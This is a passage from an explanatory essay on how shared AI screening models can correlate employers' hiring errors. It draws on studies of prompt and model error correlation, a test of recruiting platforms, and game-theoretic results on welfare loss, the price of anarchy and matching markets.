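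The best evidence that prompts matter comes from online shopping. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, asked seven models from different makers to check facts about products, such as whether a listing supported the claim that a laptop stand was silver. They tested each model with three substantially different prompts. Errors from the same model under two different prompts had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for errors from different models.

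A new prompt therefore provided some independence, though less than a new model did. Majority votes showed the same pattern, with three models using one prompt each right 91.8% of the time and one model using three prompts right 89.9% of the time. The answers counted as correct in this study depended partly on the models, because experts reviewed every case where the models' majority disagreed with the original label but only a sample of the rest.

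In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five open models judge which of two AI responses was better, using two kinds of prompt. One asked for a direct choice, and the other asked the model to rate each response before comparing them. On one set of questions, the correlation between a model's errors under the two prompts was about 0.08 lower than the correlation between different models' errors. On another set, it was 0.19 higher.

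Some of the independence in the first set came with lower accuracy. On a subset of those questions, the direct prompt was right 66% of the time and the rating prompt about 60%, where guessing would be right half the time. A less accurate prompt can reduce the overlap between two firms' mistakes simply by adding new mistakes.

There is less evidence on résumés. When Castleman had people reword a screening prompt, models became slightly worse at picking the better-qualified candidate (by 0.06 on average) and slightly better at recognising equally qualified ones (by 0.07). Rewording by an AI model made little difference to either. These averages suggest that rewording has little effect on overall accuracy, but two prompts with the same average could still misjudge different applicants.

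Telling a model to play a character is another way to vary its answers. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) reports that neither a persona nor a modified method of random sampling alone brought the similarity between a model's responses below 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Those responses were free text, so the result is only suggestive for rankings, but an employer who tells the model to be "a demanding senior recruiter" probably won't get a separate opinion.

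### Criteria that employers set and criteria they leave to the model

Employers probably gain more independence by deciding what to look for than by changing how they ask. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a similar pattern among programmers in a study of 61,565 programs published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from data. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in details such as variable names and the code for loading data, but not significantly more alike in their overall approach.

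The programs converged strongly on the same seed, the arbitrary number that many programs need to start their random calculations. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set one used 42, an old programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch attributes this to people still choosing their own methods but leaving minor details to the AI, which fills them in with the same defaults. Kaggle rewards contestants for standing out, so this pattern may not carry over to offices where nobody checks how the AI did the work.

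By the same reasoning, employers who paste in a job advertisement and ask for the best applicants leave the important choices to the model. For example, the recruiting software company Talenteria (2026) says the older version of its software scored applicants on broad default criteria, such as experience, skills and education, unless the customer changed them. The current version extracts more specific criteria from the job description. Two employers with similar advertisements would presumably get similar criteria, though customers can adjust them and some can choose which OpenAI model to use.

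Employers with different criteria may also want different people and so compete less. Different criteria make their rankings independent in the theorem's sense only when the employers want the same person but look for different signs of ability.

### Different information about the same applicant

Two firms that use identical prompts may still give the model different text about the same applicant. Applicants tailor their résumés to each job, and one firm's software may garble a document that another's reads correctly. Such differences in presentation can change a model's decision. Chen and Xiao found that decisions remained unstable in this way even when they used each model's own chat format, although doing so made several models better at identifying strong candidates.

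The order in which applicants are listed has a similar effect, although the strongest of four résumés in *Can AI Judge You?* was still the most likely to win. Two employers who list the same people in different orders will therefore make some different mistakes. But neither employer learns anything more about the applicants from the order, and both would do better with a model that ignored it.

Private information can make firms' errors more independent and their rankings more accurate at the same time. If one firm gives the model a work sample and another gives it a reference, each supplies evidence that the other lacks.

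### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. An employer might use records of past applicants and how well they did in the job. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that versions of one base model still had correlated errors after fine-tuning on different datasets, particularly if the datasets were similar. Competing employers' records are likely to describe similar people in similar jobs, so models fine-tuned on them may still make many of the same errors.

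Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned one model twice, changing only the random seed. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The correlation between the two versions is surprisingly low, but the fine-tuned judges in the study averaged only 62% accuracy, so many of their errors may have been nearly random. A more accurate model would probably make fewer errors of this kind.

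A small amount of fine-tuning may also fail to change a model's usual outputs. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 examples and asked it for metaphors. It often compared time to a river, although none of the examples did. They then added one example that compared time to a sandwich. This had no effect, and the model still used the river comparison 48% of the time. A single example was much more effective when the model was already likely to make the comparison, and the model could learn an implausible comparison if the example was repeated five to seven times.

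This experiment suggests that a few examples can reinforce a model's preferences more easily than replace them. An employer who wants to correct a model's bias against career breaks may therefore need many examples of successful employees who took one. The experiment doesn't measure shared error, because metaphors have no right answer.

### Random sampling and the test with identical CVs

Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose the less likely words. Raising it seems to do little for the variety of ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the output was often garbled. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found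 that temperature had an appreciable effect on only one of the models it tested, an early version that had learned to follow instructions but hadn't finished training. The newer model GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't let users set the temperature.

Scores can still vary a good deal. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested free trials of two recruiting platforms, Talenteria and Manatal (*Humanless Resources?*). Staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then sent the same CV to every listing for the same job. The first round used the platforms' default settings, so employers' choices could not explain any differences in the scores (*Technical Annex*, 2026).

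On Talenteria, the legal officer's CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's between 1.9 and 3.3. Scores also varied when staff sent the same CV to a single listing ten times. Manatal scored the technologist's CV more consistently, giving it 28% on eight of the ten listings. But it gave a version of that CV written by ChatGPT 55% on one listing and 78% on another.

If employers interviewed everyone who scored at least 6, only some would have interviewed the legal officer, even though the CV, job description and software were the same. Talenteria replied that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family and changed its scoring, so the current product may behave differently.

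Despite the variation, Talenteria's tool always scored the AI-written CV higher. The technologist's own CV never scored above 3.3, and the ChatGPT version never scored below 4.4, even though the ChatGPT version left out the names of employers and universities and had a placeholder where the degree should have been. If rival applicants had submitted the two CVs to ten employers using the tool, the employers would have seen somewhat different scores, but all ten would have ranked the less informative CV first. Talenteria said that it doesn't deliberately favour AI-written CVs, but that a CV tailored to a job description may match that description more closely.

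The test covered one person for each job, so it can't show how often random variation would reverse the order of two real applicants. But it shows that a tool can give unstable scores and still make the same mistake every time.

### Partial independence in the worked example

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cora, two adopters always receive the same ranking. Suppose instead that they receive independent, equally accurate rankings with probability λ, and the same ranking otherwise. Setting λ = 0 gives the original theorem's setting, and at λ = 1 the adopters' rankings are as independent as those of two private evaluators. The private evaluators still have accuracy 2 and make independent errors.

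Let V be what the second firm expects when the two adopters' rankings are independent. With a shared ranking it expects 1, so the welfare of two adopters is

W_AA = U_A + 1 + λ(V − 1)

At accuracy 2.2, U_A is 1.4776 and V is 1.0562, so welfare is 2.4776 + 0.0562λ. This equals the welfare with two private evaluators, 2.4830, when λ is about 0.10. If the adopters get independent rankings more than about a tenth of the time, using this model no longer reduces welfare below that level.

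But λ also affects whether firms adopt the model. If a firm's rival has adopted it, the firm will accept a less accurate model when it might get an independent ranking than when it is certain to get the same ranking as its rival. At λ = 0.5, the harm reappears when the model's accuracy is between about 2.07 and 2.10.

| Probability of independent rankings (λ) | Harmful accuracies | Largest loss of welfare |
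|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 to 2.22 | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 2.12 to 2.20 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 2.10 to 2.16 | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 2.07 to 2.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 2.03 to 2.05 | 0.2% |
| 1 | none | none |

The proof of Theorem 1 explains why the harmful range closes only at λ = 1. When the model is exactly as accurate as a private evaluator, a firm that hires after an adopter loses the following amount by adopting too:

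U_AH − U_AA = (1 − λ) × Pr(π₁ ≠ σ₁) × E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁]

In the example, this loss is 0.0544 × (1 − λ). When λ is below 1, the loss is positive, so a firm adopts the model only if it is somewhat more accurate than the firm's own evaluator. The rest of the proof then applies as before. At λ = 1, a firm is indifferent when the model is exactly as accurate as the private evaluators, so an adopter is no tougher a rival than a firm using its own evaluator, and the harm disappears.

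The range narrows because its upper limit falls faster than its lower limit. More independence between adopters' rankings raises their welfare directly, so a less accurate model is enough to make up the loss. It also encourages firms to adopt at a lower accuracy, but this threshold moves less because the decision to adopt is more sensitive to accuracy. A better model both improves an adopter's choices and hurts firms that don't adopt it.

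More independence (a higher λ) can make firms worse off. At accuracy 2.10 and λ = 0, one firm can adopt the shared model while the other keeps its private evaluator, for a combined welfare of 2.496. Once λ passes 0.25, the second firm also adopts the model, and combined welfare drops to about 2.468. It returns to the level of two private evaluators only when λ reaches 0.52.

### Useful variation and mere noise

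The calculation assumes that the independent rankings are as accurate as the shared one. Adding random noise makes rankings less accurate. Suppose a tool gives each of two firms the shared ranking, of accuracy 2.2, nine times in ten, and otherwise a separate random ordering of the candidates. At least one firm then departs from the shared ranking 19% of the time. Each firm's expected hire is worth 1.2185, compared with 1.2388 if both always used the shared ranking, and 1.2441 if they instead received independent rankings of full accuracy 19% of the time.

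The noisy tool might still pass an employer's test, because it puts Ana first 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than a private evaluator does. But a firm whose rival already used the tool would do better to keep using a private evaluator, which would give it an expected hire worth 1.2401.

The value of variation between a model's runs depends on what the firm would otherwise use. If the alternative is one run that all firms share, separate runs that are equally accurate make the firms' rankings somewhat more independent. But a firm could also average many runs for each applicant, which would cancel much of the random error and make its ranking more accurate. Averaging would also bring its ranking closer to that of any rival that did the same with the same prompt.

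Employers can also use averaging to test why their scores differ. If two employers' scores converge when each averages many runs, the difference was random. If the scores still differ, the cause is in the employers' prompts, criteria, data or fine-tuning. The employers would then need records of job performance to find out whether their set-ups have different strengths or one is worse.

In this example, the error correlation corresponds to 1 − λ, so published correlations give a rough idea of λ. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 when asking one model the same question repeatedly, which corresponds to a λ of 0.20. Scarinci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 across prompts, which corresponds to a λ of 0.47. Either value of λ would prevent the harm at accuracy 2.2. At 2.10, two firms would both adopt the model if they used different prompts but not if they used the same one. If both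 adopted it, welfare would be about 0.1% lower than with two private evaluators.

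## How large the loss can be with many firms and many models

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cora, sharing an algorithm reduces the combined value of the two firms' hires by at most about 0.8%. That figure is for two firms, three candidates and one choice of values. In larger markets, the loss can be much larger or zero, depending on the errors evaluators make and whether a firm can stop using the shared model.

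### The losses in the original paper

Kleinberg and Raghavan give only a few figures for the size of the loss. In one case, two firms choose among three candidates whose values come from a uniform distribution centred on zero, and the evaluators' noise is Gaussian. At some levels of accuracy, both firms adopt the algorithm and welfare is about 4% lower than with private evaluators.

Most of the gap between 4% and 0.8% comes from where zero is set on the scale of values. If the average candidate is worth zero, random hiring yields nothing on average, so the 4% is a share of what screening adds to random hiring. Ana, Ben and Cora are worth 1 on average. Subtracting 1 from each of their values doesn't change any firm's choice, but it raises the largest percentage loss in that example to about 4%.

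An employer might subtract a constant from a worker's value to account for wages. The table uses an accuracy of about 2.137, where the loss is greatest. The loss is 0.020 in every row, so its share of the total rises as the total shrinks.

| Subtracted from each candidate's value | Welfare if both stay private | Welfare if both adopt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.483 | 2.463 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.463 | 4% |
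| 1.2 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 24% |
| 1.235 | 0.013 | −0.007 | more than all of it |

In the last row, the firms make a small profit with private evaluators and lose money with the shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that welfare can change sign in this way when some candidates are worth less than they cost. An employer who expected to lose money would probably leave the post empty, but firms in the model always hire.

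The paradox can also occur with three firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed a case with four candidates whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an algorithm of accuracy 2, and private evaluators of accuracy 1.75. The expected value of each firm's hire is about 0.551 if all three firms adopt the algorithm and 0.552 if none does. Random hiring would give 0.5 and perfect hiring 0.6, so the firms lose roughly 2% of the improvement over random hiring that their private evaluators provide. With two firms under the Mallows model, the paradox can arise for every pool of candidates and every private accuracy. It remained an open question whether the same is true for three or more firms.

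Firms in larger markets don't necessarily all use the same source. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out what five firms would do if they hired in a known order from six candidates. When the algorithm is more accurate than the private evaluators, the first firm always uses it. The other four use private evaluators if the algorithm is only slightly more accurate, and the algorithm if it is much more accurate. Between these extremes, each of the 16 possible patterns of choices by those four firms is best at some combination of accuracies, so the firms can, for example, alternate between the two sources.

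### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg and colleagues found a limit on the loss that holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources. They measure the loss by the price of anarchy, the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cora, this ratio is at most about 1.015. It peaks just above accuracy 2.137, where welfare is 2.463 instead of the 2.501 that adoption by one firm would give.

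Their main result is that the price of anarchy is at most 2, so firms that choose selfishly still get at least half of the best achievable welfare. The best arrangement is at least as good as every firm evaluating privately, so universal adoption still leaves firms with at least half the welfare they would have had without the algorithm.

The result requires every source to be stochastically consistent. This means that if two candidates could fill two places in a ranking, and everyone else's place is fixed, the better candidate must be at least as likely to get the higher place as the lower one. For instance, a private evaluator in the example ranks the candidates Ana, Ben, Cora 38.1% of the time and Cora, Ben, Ana 4.8% of the time.

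All Mallows rankings of this kind are consistent, because swapping two correctly ordered candidates always adds at least one wrong pair. Independent noise also gives consistent rankings if its density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Gaussian, Laplacian, uniform and logistic densities are all log-concave. Rankings are therefore consistent under every noise model for which Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the paradox occurs.

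### Why the limit is two

The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement, keeping the order in which firms hire the same. Call the person whom a firm hires in the best arrangement its ideal hire. In the equilibrium, some firms find that a rival has already taken their ideal hire, while others find that person still available. Let T be the expected total value of the ideal hires already taken and R that of the ones who remain. Together they make up the best achievable welfare:

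T + R = W_best

The people counted in T all have jobs in the equilibrium, though at other firms. Equilibrium welfare, W_eq, is therefore at least T.

Now suppose that a single firm switched to the source it uses in the best arrangement. If its ideal hire were still available, it would hire that person or someone whom its ranking puts higher. Stochastic consistency ensures that the higher-ranked person is at least as good on average. Added up over all firms, the hires from these separate switches would be worth at least R. But no firm in an equilibrium can gain by switching, so W_eq must be at least R too. Adding the two inequalities gives

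2 × W_eq ≥ T + R = W_best

The same argument covers firms that learn by trial and error without ever reaching an equilibrium, as long as none of them would have done better over time by sticking to one source. The argument fails if rivals use inconsistent sources, because the fact that a candidate is still available can then suggest that the candidate is weak, and a firm might do worse with a candidate it ranks higher.

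The proof also assumes that no candidate has a negative value, so the limit of one half applies to the loss in what workers produce. The loss in profit can be much larger. If each hire in the example were paid 1.23, the best arrangement would yield about 14 times as much profit as universal adoption.

### Examples with a large loss

Kleinberg and colleagues show with an example that the limit can't be lower than 2. In a version with 100 firms, the pool is extremely large, but only two candidates have any value, one worth 1 and the other 0.98. The firms can use either of two shared rankings. Ranking A always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Ranking B puts both valuable candidates among the first 100, in random positions.

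If every firm uses B, the firms go down the same list and hire both valuable candidates, for a total value of 1.98. If every firm uses A, the first firm hires the best candidate and the other 99 choose almost at random from candidates with no value, so the total is about 1.

Yet no firm wants to abandon A, because staying is very slightly better than switching to B. A firm that stays has a 1% chance of hiring first and getting the best candidate. A firm that switches has about a 1% chance of getting the candidate worth 0.98 and only a 0.01% chance of getting the best one.

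The firms share a single ranking in both outcomes, so this example shows the loss from choosing the wrong shared source. It doesn't show that private evaluators would have done better, but a modified version does. Suppose B is private, so that each firm draws its own version, with the two valuable candidates in independent random places. A is still the dominant choice, because a lone firm that leaves A has the same odds as before, and if other firms have left too, the best candidate is more likely to be available to a firm that uses A.

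If every firm uses a private ranking, some firm hires the best candidate about 63% of the time, and the same is true of the second best. Total welfare is about 1.26, so having every firm adopt A instead lowers it by a fifth. Welfare is highest, at about 1.62, when one firm uses A and the other 99 use private rankings. The loss can therefore be far greater than in the example with Ana, Ben and Cora, even with a single shared algorithm and consistent private evaluators.

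A loss this large requires an unusual combination of an algorithm that always identifies the best candidate but provides no information about the others, and a pool in which almost nobody is worth hiring. Hedden and Raghavan note that the price of anarchy can be much smaller than 2 outside pathological cases. A milder version might arise in markets for rare talent, where a few people account for most of the value and a screening tool reliably spots only the most obvious of them.

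### Biased rankings

If rankings can be inconsistent, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. The smallest case in Kleinberg and colleagues' construction has two firms and four candidates, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. The shared algorithm always ranks the candidate worth 2 first and the one worth 0 second. Private evaluators always rank the candidate worth 1 first and the one worth 3 second.

Two private firms hire the candidates worth 1 and 3, totaling 4, while two adopters hire the candidates worth 2 and 0, totaling 2. But each firm expects the same value whether or not it adopts, which is 2 if its rival is private and 1 if its rival has adopted. If the candidates worth 3 and 1 were worth slightly less, adoption would be strictly dominant. With more firms, the ratio of the private total to the adopters' total grows in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues call the construction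 unrealistic, and it does require evaluators who reliably prefer a worse candidate to a better one.

For less extreme bias they derive a limit that depends on how badly a source violates consistency. Let the right order of any two candidates be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong order, again with everyone else's place fixed. The price of anarchy is then at most

1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

The factor (1 − δ) appears twice because the switching argument relies on two rankings, one from the firm that switches and one from the firm that would have taken the higher-ranked person in the best arrangement.

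| δ | Lowest chance of the right order | Price of anarchy at most | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 2.23 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 2.56 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 3.04 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 101 | 1% |

Slight bias weakens the guarantee only a little. But δ depends on the worst-treated pair of candidates, so one strong bias is enough to make the guarantee useless. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose its own summary over a human one in about 91% of pairs. If a strong applicant wrote their own summary and a weaker one used GPT-4o, the model might rank them correctly only about 9% of the time, as in the last row.

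The 99% figure is a ceiling on the welfare loss from using GPT-4o, and the actual loss could be tiny. If strong and weak applicants were equally likely to use the model, its preference would favour each group equally often, and δ might be much lower. The guarantee is weakest when a bias benefits weaker applicants.

### Large markets with light-tailed errors

*Monoculture in Matching Markets*, by Peng and Garg, reaches a conclusion much less favourable to shared algorithms. In its model, many firms, each with several jobs to fill, compete for a very large number of applicants, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. All firms agree on what makes a good applicant, but each sees only a score equal to the applicant's true value plus noise. Every firm sees the same score under monoculture, while under polyculture the noise is independent across firms.

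Applicants have random preferences among the firms. The outcome is a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. Every firm therefore has the same cutoff score. Applicants get an offer from each firm where they score above the cutoff and accept the one they like best. Under monoculture, that is always their first choice.

An applicant needs only one firm's score to clear the cutoff, so under polyculture their highest score determines whether they are hired. If the noise has light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, then with enough firms the largest error in each applicant's favour is nearly the same for everyone. That error raises the cutoff without changing who clears it. As the number of firms grows, the market therefore hires almost only the best applicants, even though the firms share no information. Under monoculture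 every firm gives an applicant the same score, with the same error, so adding firms doesn't make the hires any better.

How soon this happens depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.29 for a single error and only 0.04 for the largest of 25. Gaussian errors even out much more slowly. If a single error has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation is still about 0.43 for the largest of 100 and about 0.35 for the largest of 1,000. With Gaussian errors, a market of realistic size would remove much of the luck but not nearly all of it.

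The room for improvement left by the shared ranking also limits the benefit. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, Gaussian candidate values (standard deviation 1) and Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5). Independent rankings gave better hires than one equally accurate shared ranking, whether firms hired in turn or at the same time. A shared ranking that averaged all the independent ones did slightly better still.

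If values and noise are Gaussian, the share of perfect hiring's gain over random hiring that a single ranking captures equals the correlation between its scores and the true values. In this simulation the correlation is 0.89, so perfect hiring could add only the remaining 11%. If the correlation were 0.5, which may be closer to the truth for predictions of job performance, a single ranking would capture only half.

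### Heavy-tailed errors

The opposite happens when errors have heavy tails. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) prove that as the number of independent evaluators grows, every applicant's chance of getting a place approaches the same number, whatever their true value. In the limit, the evaluators together do no better than a lottery, even though each may be reasonably good. The paper is about colleges and students, but the same mathematics applies to employers.

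This happens because more evaluators give each applicant more chances, so the cutoff has to rise to keep the number of successful applicants equal to the number of places. Eventually only people with a very large error in their favor can clear it. Whether ability still matters among them depends on the noise. If two applicants differ in value by 1, the weaker one needs an error larger by 1 to clear the same cutoff. The table shows the weaker applicant's chance of clearing one firm's cutoff as a percentage of the stronger applicant's chance.

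| Noise | Stronger applicant needs an error above 2 | Above 4 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 6% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Pareto, with a 1/x² chance of an error above x | 44% | 64% | 83% |

A higher cutoff makes ability matter more with Gaussian noise but less with Pareto noise, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. Ability matters less in the Pareto case because someone lucky enough to have an error above 10 quite probably has one above 11 too.

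Exponential noise lies between these cases. In a simulation with 2,000 students and 1,000 places, Peng and Garg found that adding colleges barely changed students' chances. With Gumbel noise (the Plackett-Luce model), adding identical firms doesn't change applicants' chances at all, because the largest of several Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single one plus a constant, and the constant only raises the cutoff. Firms therefore hire equally good people under polyculture and monoculture, as in the two-firm case.

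If employers' errors are heavy-tailed, a shared algorithm is better for them than equally accurate independent evaluators, since a single noisy score still contains some information about ability. Errors might be heavy-tailed if an evaluator occasionally misjudges an applicant completely, such as by confusing two people with the same name. Bounded scores, such as marks out of ten, can't produce errors that large, although an evaluator could still give a ten to the wrong person.

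### Tests with trained models

Peng and Garg also replaced the mathematical noise with the errors of real prediction models. They trained 45 simple models on Texas census data, each using two of ten facts about a person to predict whether their income was above $50,000. They then simulated five firms that each hired 1,000 people from a pool of 13,593 and wanted as many high earners as possible, with income as a stand-in for being a good employee.

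Peng and Garg picked 50 sets of five similarly accurate models. In 47 of them, firms that each used a different model hired more high earners than firms that all shared one model, whichever of the five they shared. In California, using different models beat sharing any of the five in only 19 of 50 sets, though it beat the average result of sharing one in 44. They suggest that the errors there may not have had light enough tails.

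The test probably makes polyculture look like a better alternative to a shared AI model than it would be in practice. Each prediction model was given a different pair of facts, whereas commercial language models would all be given the same résumé. The test also let some people apply to more firms than others, as happens in real markets, and this works against polyculture. With different models, each extra application is another chance of a lucky score, so a weak applicant who applies widely can displace a better one. When each applicant applied to between one and five firms at random, accuracy in the Texas markets changed by 1.54% on average with different models, but by only 0.056% with a shared one.

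All firms in the basic model want the same people. Peng and Garg show that similar results hold for any large group of colleges that agree on who is best, whatever other colleges want. In a market with many kinds of employer, firms could therefore hire very well in one occupation and almost at random in another.

### Whether firms can leave

Peng and Garg fix in advance whether the firms share an algorithm, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues let each firm choose its own way of evaluating applicants. Hedden and Raghavan use this difference to reconcile the two results. If a shared algorithm overlooks many good applicants, any firm that evaluates applicants differently can hire them. Firms will therefore keep abandoning the shared algorithm until it is accurate enough that they no longer gain by switching.

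Monoculture can be arbitrarily bad if employers are forced into it. For example, if a regulator made all employers use an algorithm that ranked people at random, they would hire at random for as long as the rule lasted. Without the rule, any employer with a better evaluator would stop using the algorithm at once, so an algorithm that employers choose must at least be good enough to keep them using it.

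This argument is persuasive, but it isn't a proof for Peng and Garg's market, where firms make offers at the same time and applicants choose among them. Kleinberg and colleagues leave the price of anarchy in that market open. Their proof for log-concave noise doesn't extend to heavy-tailed errors, because no heavy-tailed distribution is log-concave.

To stop using the shared model, a firm also needs another way to evaluate applicants. The price of anarchy compares only the arrangements possible with the sources firms actually have. If every employer has dismissed its recruiters and can use only the shared model, there is one possible arrangement, and the price of anarchy is exactly 1 however many good applicants the model misses. A low figure may therefore mean either that firms have chosen well or that they have no alternative. The reassuring result depends on firms being able to leave the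 model, and an employer can keep that option by retaining a few recruiters who can work without it.

### Correlated errors and the limits

All these limits assume independent sources. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two firms share errors only if they choose exactly the same source, both for the limit of 2 and for the formula for biased rankings. Peng and Garg likewise give each firm under polyculture its own independent noise, in their results for both light and heavy tails. None of these results covers two AI models that make similar but not identical mistakes.

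The effect of correlation is easy to calculate for light-tailed noise in a large market. Each firm's Gaussian error about an applicant can be split into a part that all firms share and a part of its own. As the number of firms grows, the separate parts add almost the same amount to every applicant's best score, as before, leaving only the shared part. If any two firms' errors have a correlation of r, a share r of the error variance remains, however many firms there are.

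With the values and noise from Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, a single shared ranking captures 89% of the possible gain over random hiring, and a very large number of independent rankings would capture nearly all of it. If the rankings' errors have a correlation of 0.4, even a very large number of them would capture only about 95%. Chen measured correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between models from different makers, but those were for whether answers were right or wrong, not for scores. By this rough comparison, switching from one shared model to many different models would bring a little over half the benefit of switching to many independent evaluators.

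The limit of 2 is harder to adjust. Its proof relies on a firm learning nothing about the mistakes in its private ranking when it sees whom its rivals have hired. If the firm's model resembles its rivals' models, it can learn about those mistakes from their choices. The limit might still hold for correlated models, but nobody has proved it.

### When adoption also saves money

A fairly small saving on recruiting is enough to remove the harm in the example with Ana, Ben and Cora.

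Let each firm that adopts save c, in the same units as the candidates' values. Both firms then adopt to their joint cost if

U_H + U_AH < U_A + U_AA + 2c < U_H + U_HH

The saving is doubled because each sum is twice a firm's expected utility. The two inequalities can both hold only if the algorithm is more accurate than the private evaluators.

As c rises, the harmful range moves down towards the private evaluators' accuracy of 2 and narrows.

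| Saving per adopting firm (c) | Harmful accuracies | Largest loss, counting the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.14 to 2.22 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.08 to 2.14 | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 2.03 to 2.06 | 0.2% |
| 0.0272 or more | none | none |

The range closes when firms are willing to adopt an algorithm that is only as accurate as their private evaluators. This happens when the saving equals half of the advantage that an independent ranking gives the firm hiring second:

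c = (U_AH − U_AA)/2 = (1.0544 − 1)/2 = 0.0272

That is about 2% of the 1.2415 that each firm expects from its hire without the algorithm. This percentage again depends on where the scale of values starts, so comparing the saving with the difference in value between two candidates may be more useful. If Ana is worth $50,000 more to an employer than Ben, a saving of about $1,360 per hire is enough.

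In other markets, the saving may have to be much larger. In the example with 100 firms, private versions of ranking B and two valuable candidates, each firm's expected value is 0.0126 without the shared algorithm and 0.0100 with it. To make up the difference, the saving would have to be about a fifth of the 0.0126.

With a larger saving, firms may adopt an algorithm that is worse than their own evaluators. If adopting saves 0.05 in the three-candidate example, both firms will adopt an algorithm of accuracy 1.9. Each firm's hire is then worth 1.2005 on average, 3.3% less than before, but the firm's total payoff, including the saving, rises from 1.2415 to 1.2505. A hospital that recruits nurses this way gains overall, but its patients get slightly worse nurses and may receive none of the saving.

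## What deployers, markets and model providers can do to reduce the loss

The firms in Theorem 1 only choose a source and follow its ranking. Real employers can also skip applicants whom their rivals will pursue, or overrule the model. Popular candidates can ask for more money, platforms can publish information about demand, and model providers can train more than one version. Most of these responses would help someone, but each is likely to happen only if the party that has to act also gains.

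### Avoiding the applicants everyone else wants

Baek and colleagues model firms that interview simultaneously. Each applicant's score, which all firms share, is the probability of passing an interview, and an applicant with several offers accepts one at random. Suppose two firms can each interview a fifth of the applicants, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone who passes one firm's interview would also pass the other's. Together the firms hire 18% of the applicants if both interview the top fifth, and 32% if they split the top two fifths between them.

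Neither firm has a reason to break this arrangement. If both firms interview the same applicant, each has at most a 50% chance of hiring them, while a firm with no competition has a 60% chance of hiring even the weakest applicant in the top two fifths. The firm that interviews the lower of the two fifths still hires 14% of all applicants, compared with 9% when both firms interview the top scorers.

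The benefit of firms avoiding one another grows with the number of firms, N. When each firm can interview only a few people, firms that avoid one another hire almost N times as many people as firms that don't. In all the cases that Baek and colleagues computed, the most hires a central planner could achieve was less than 1.15 times the number that self-interested firms achieved.

To behave this way, a firm must know where its rivals are looking, and learning this from experience would take a long time. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of hiring each person it interviews from one group and a 15% chance for another. To identify the better group nine times in ten, it would have to interview 162 people from each, and its rivals would have to keep their plans fixed in the meantime. Baek and colleagues conclude that the hiring platform has to tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant.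 A platform that charges per hire would gain from doing so, but one that charges per interview might lose, because firms that spread out need far fewer interviews to fill the same posts.

Applicants gain as a group because more of them find work, although the strongest have fewer offers to choose from.

This strategy doesn't directly address the loss in Theorem 1, but it may help indirectly. In the example with two firms, spreading out extends interviews from the top fifth to the top two fifths, and some of the people the model underrates will be in the second fifth. An interview gives them a chance to correct the mistake. Baek and colleagues don't measure this benefit because they assume the scores are right.

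### Asking the same model how to be different

An employer might ask its AI model which good applicants its rivals will overlook. If the rivals ask the same model, they may all try to hire the same overlooked people.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well people and language models avoid giving the same answer as a partner. They gave 12 open-ended requests, such as naming any city in the world, to 301 people and 16 models. One version asked only for a valid answer. Another offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third offered one for giving a different answer. People could earn a real one-dollar bonus, but for the models the reward was only mentioned in the prompt. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

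| Partners | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Any two of the 16 models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models' written reasoning fit the task. When copies of a model had to give different answers, most of that reasoning was about choosing something obscure. But two copies that reason in the same way can choose the same obscure answer. Agreement varied widely between models, from 11% between copies of DeepSeek-R1 to 93% between copies of Gemma 3 27B. The experiment dates from November 2025, so current models may do better.

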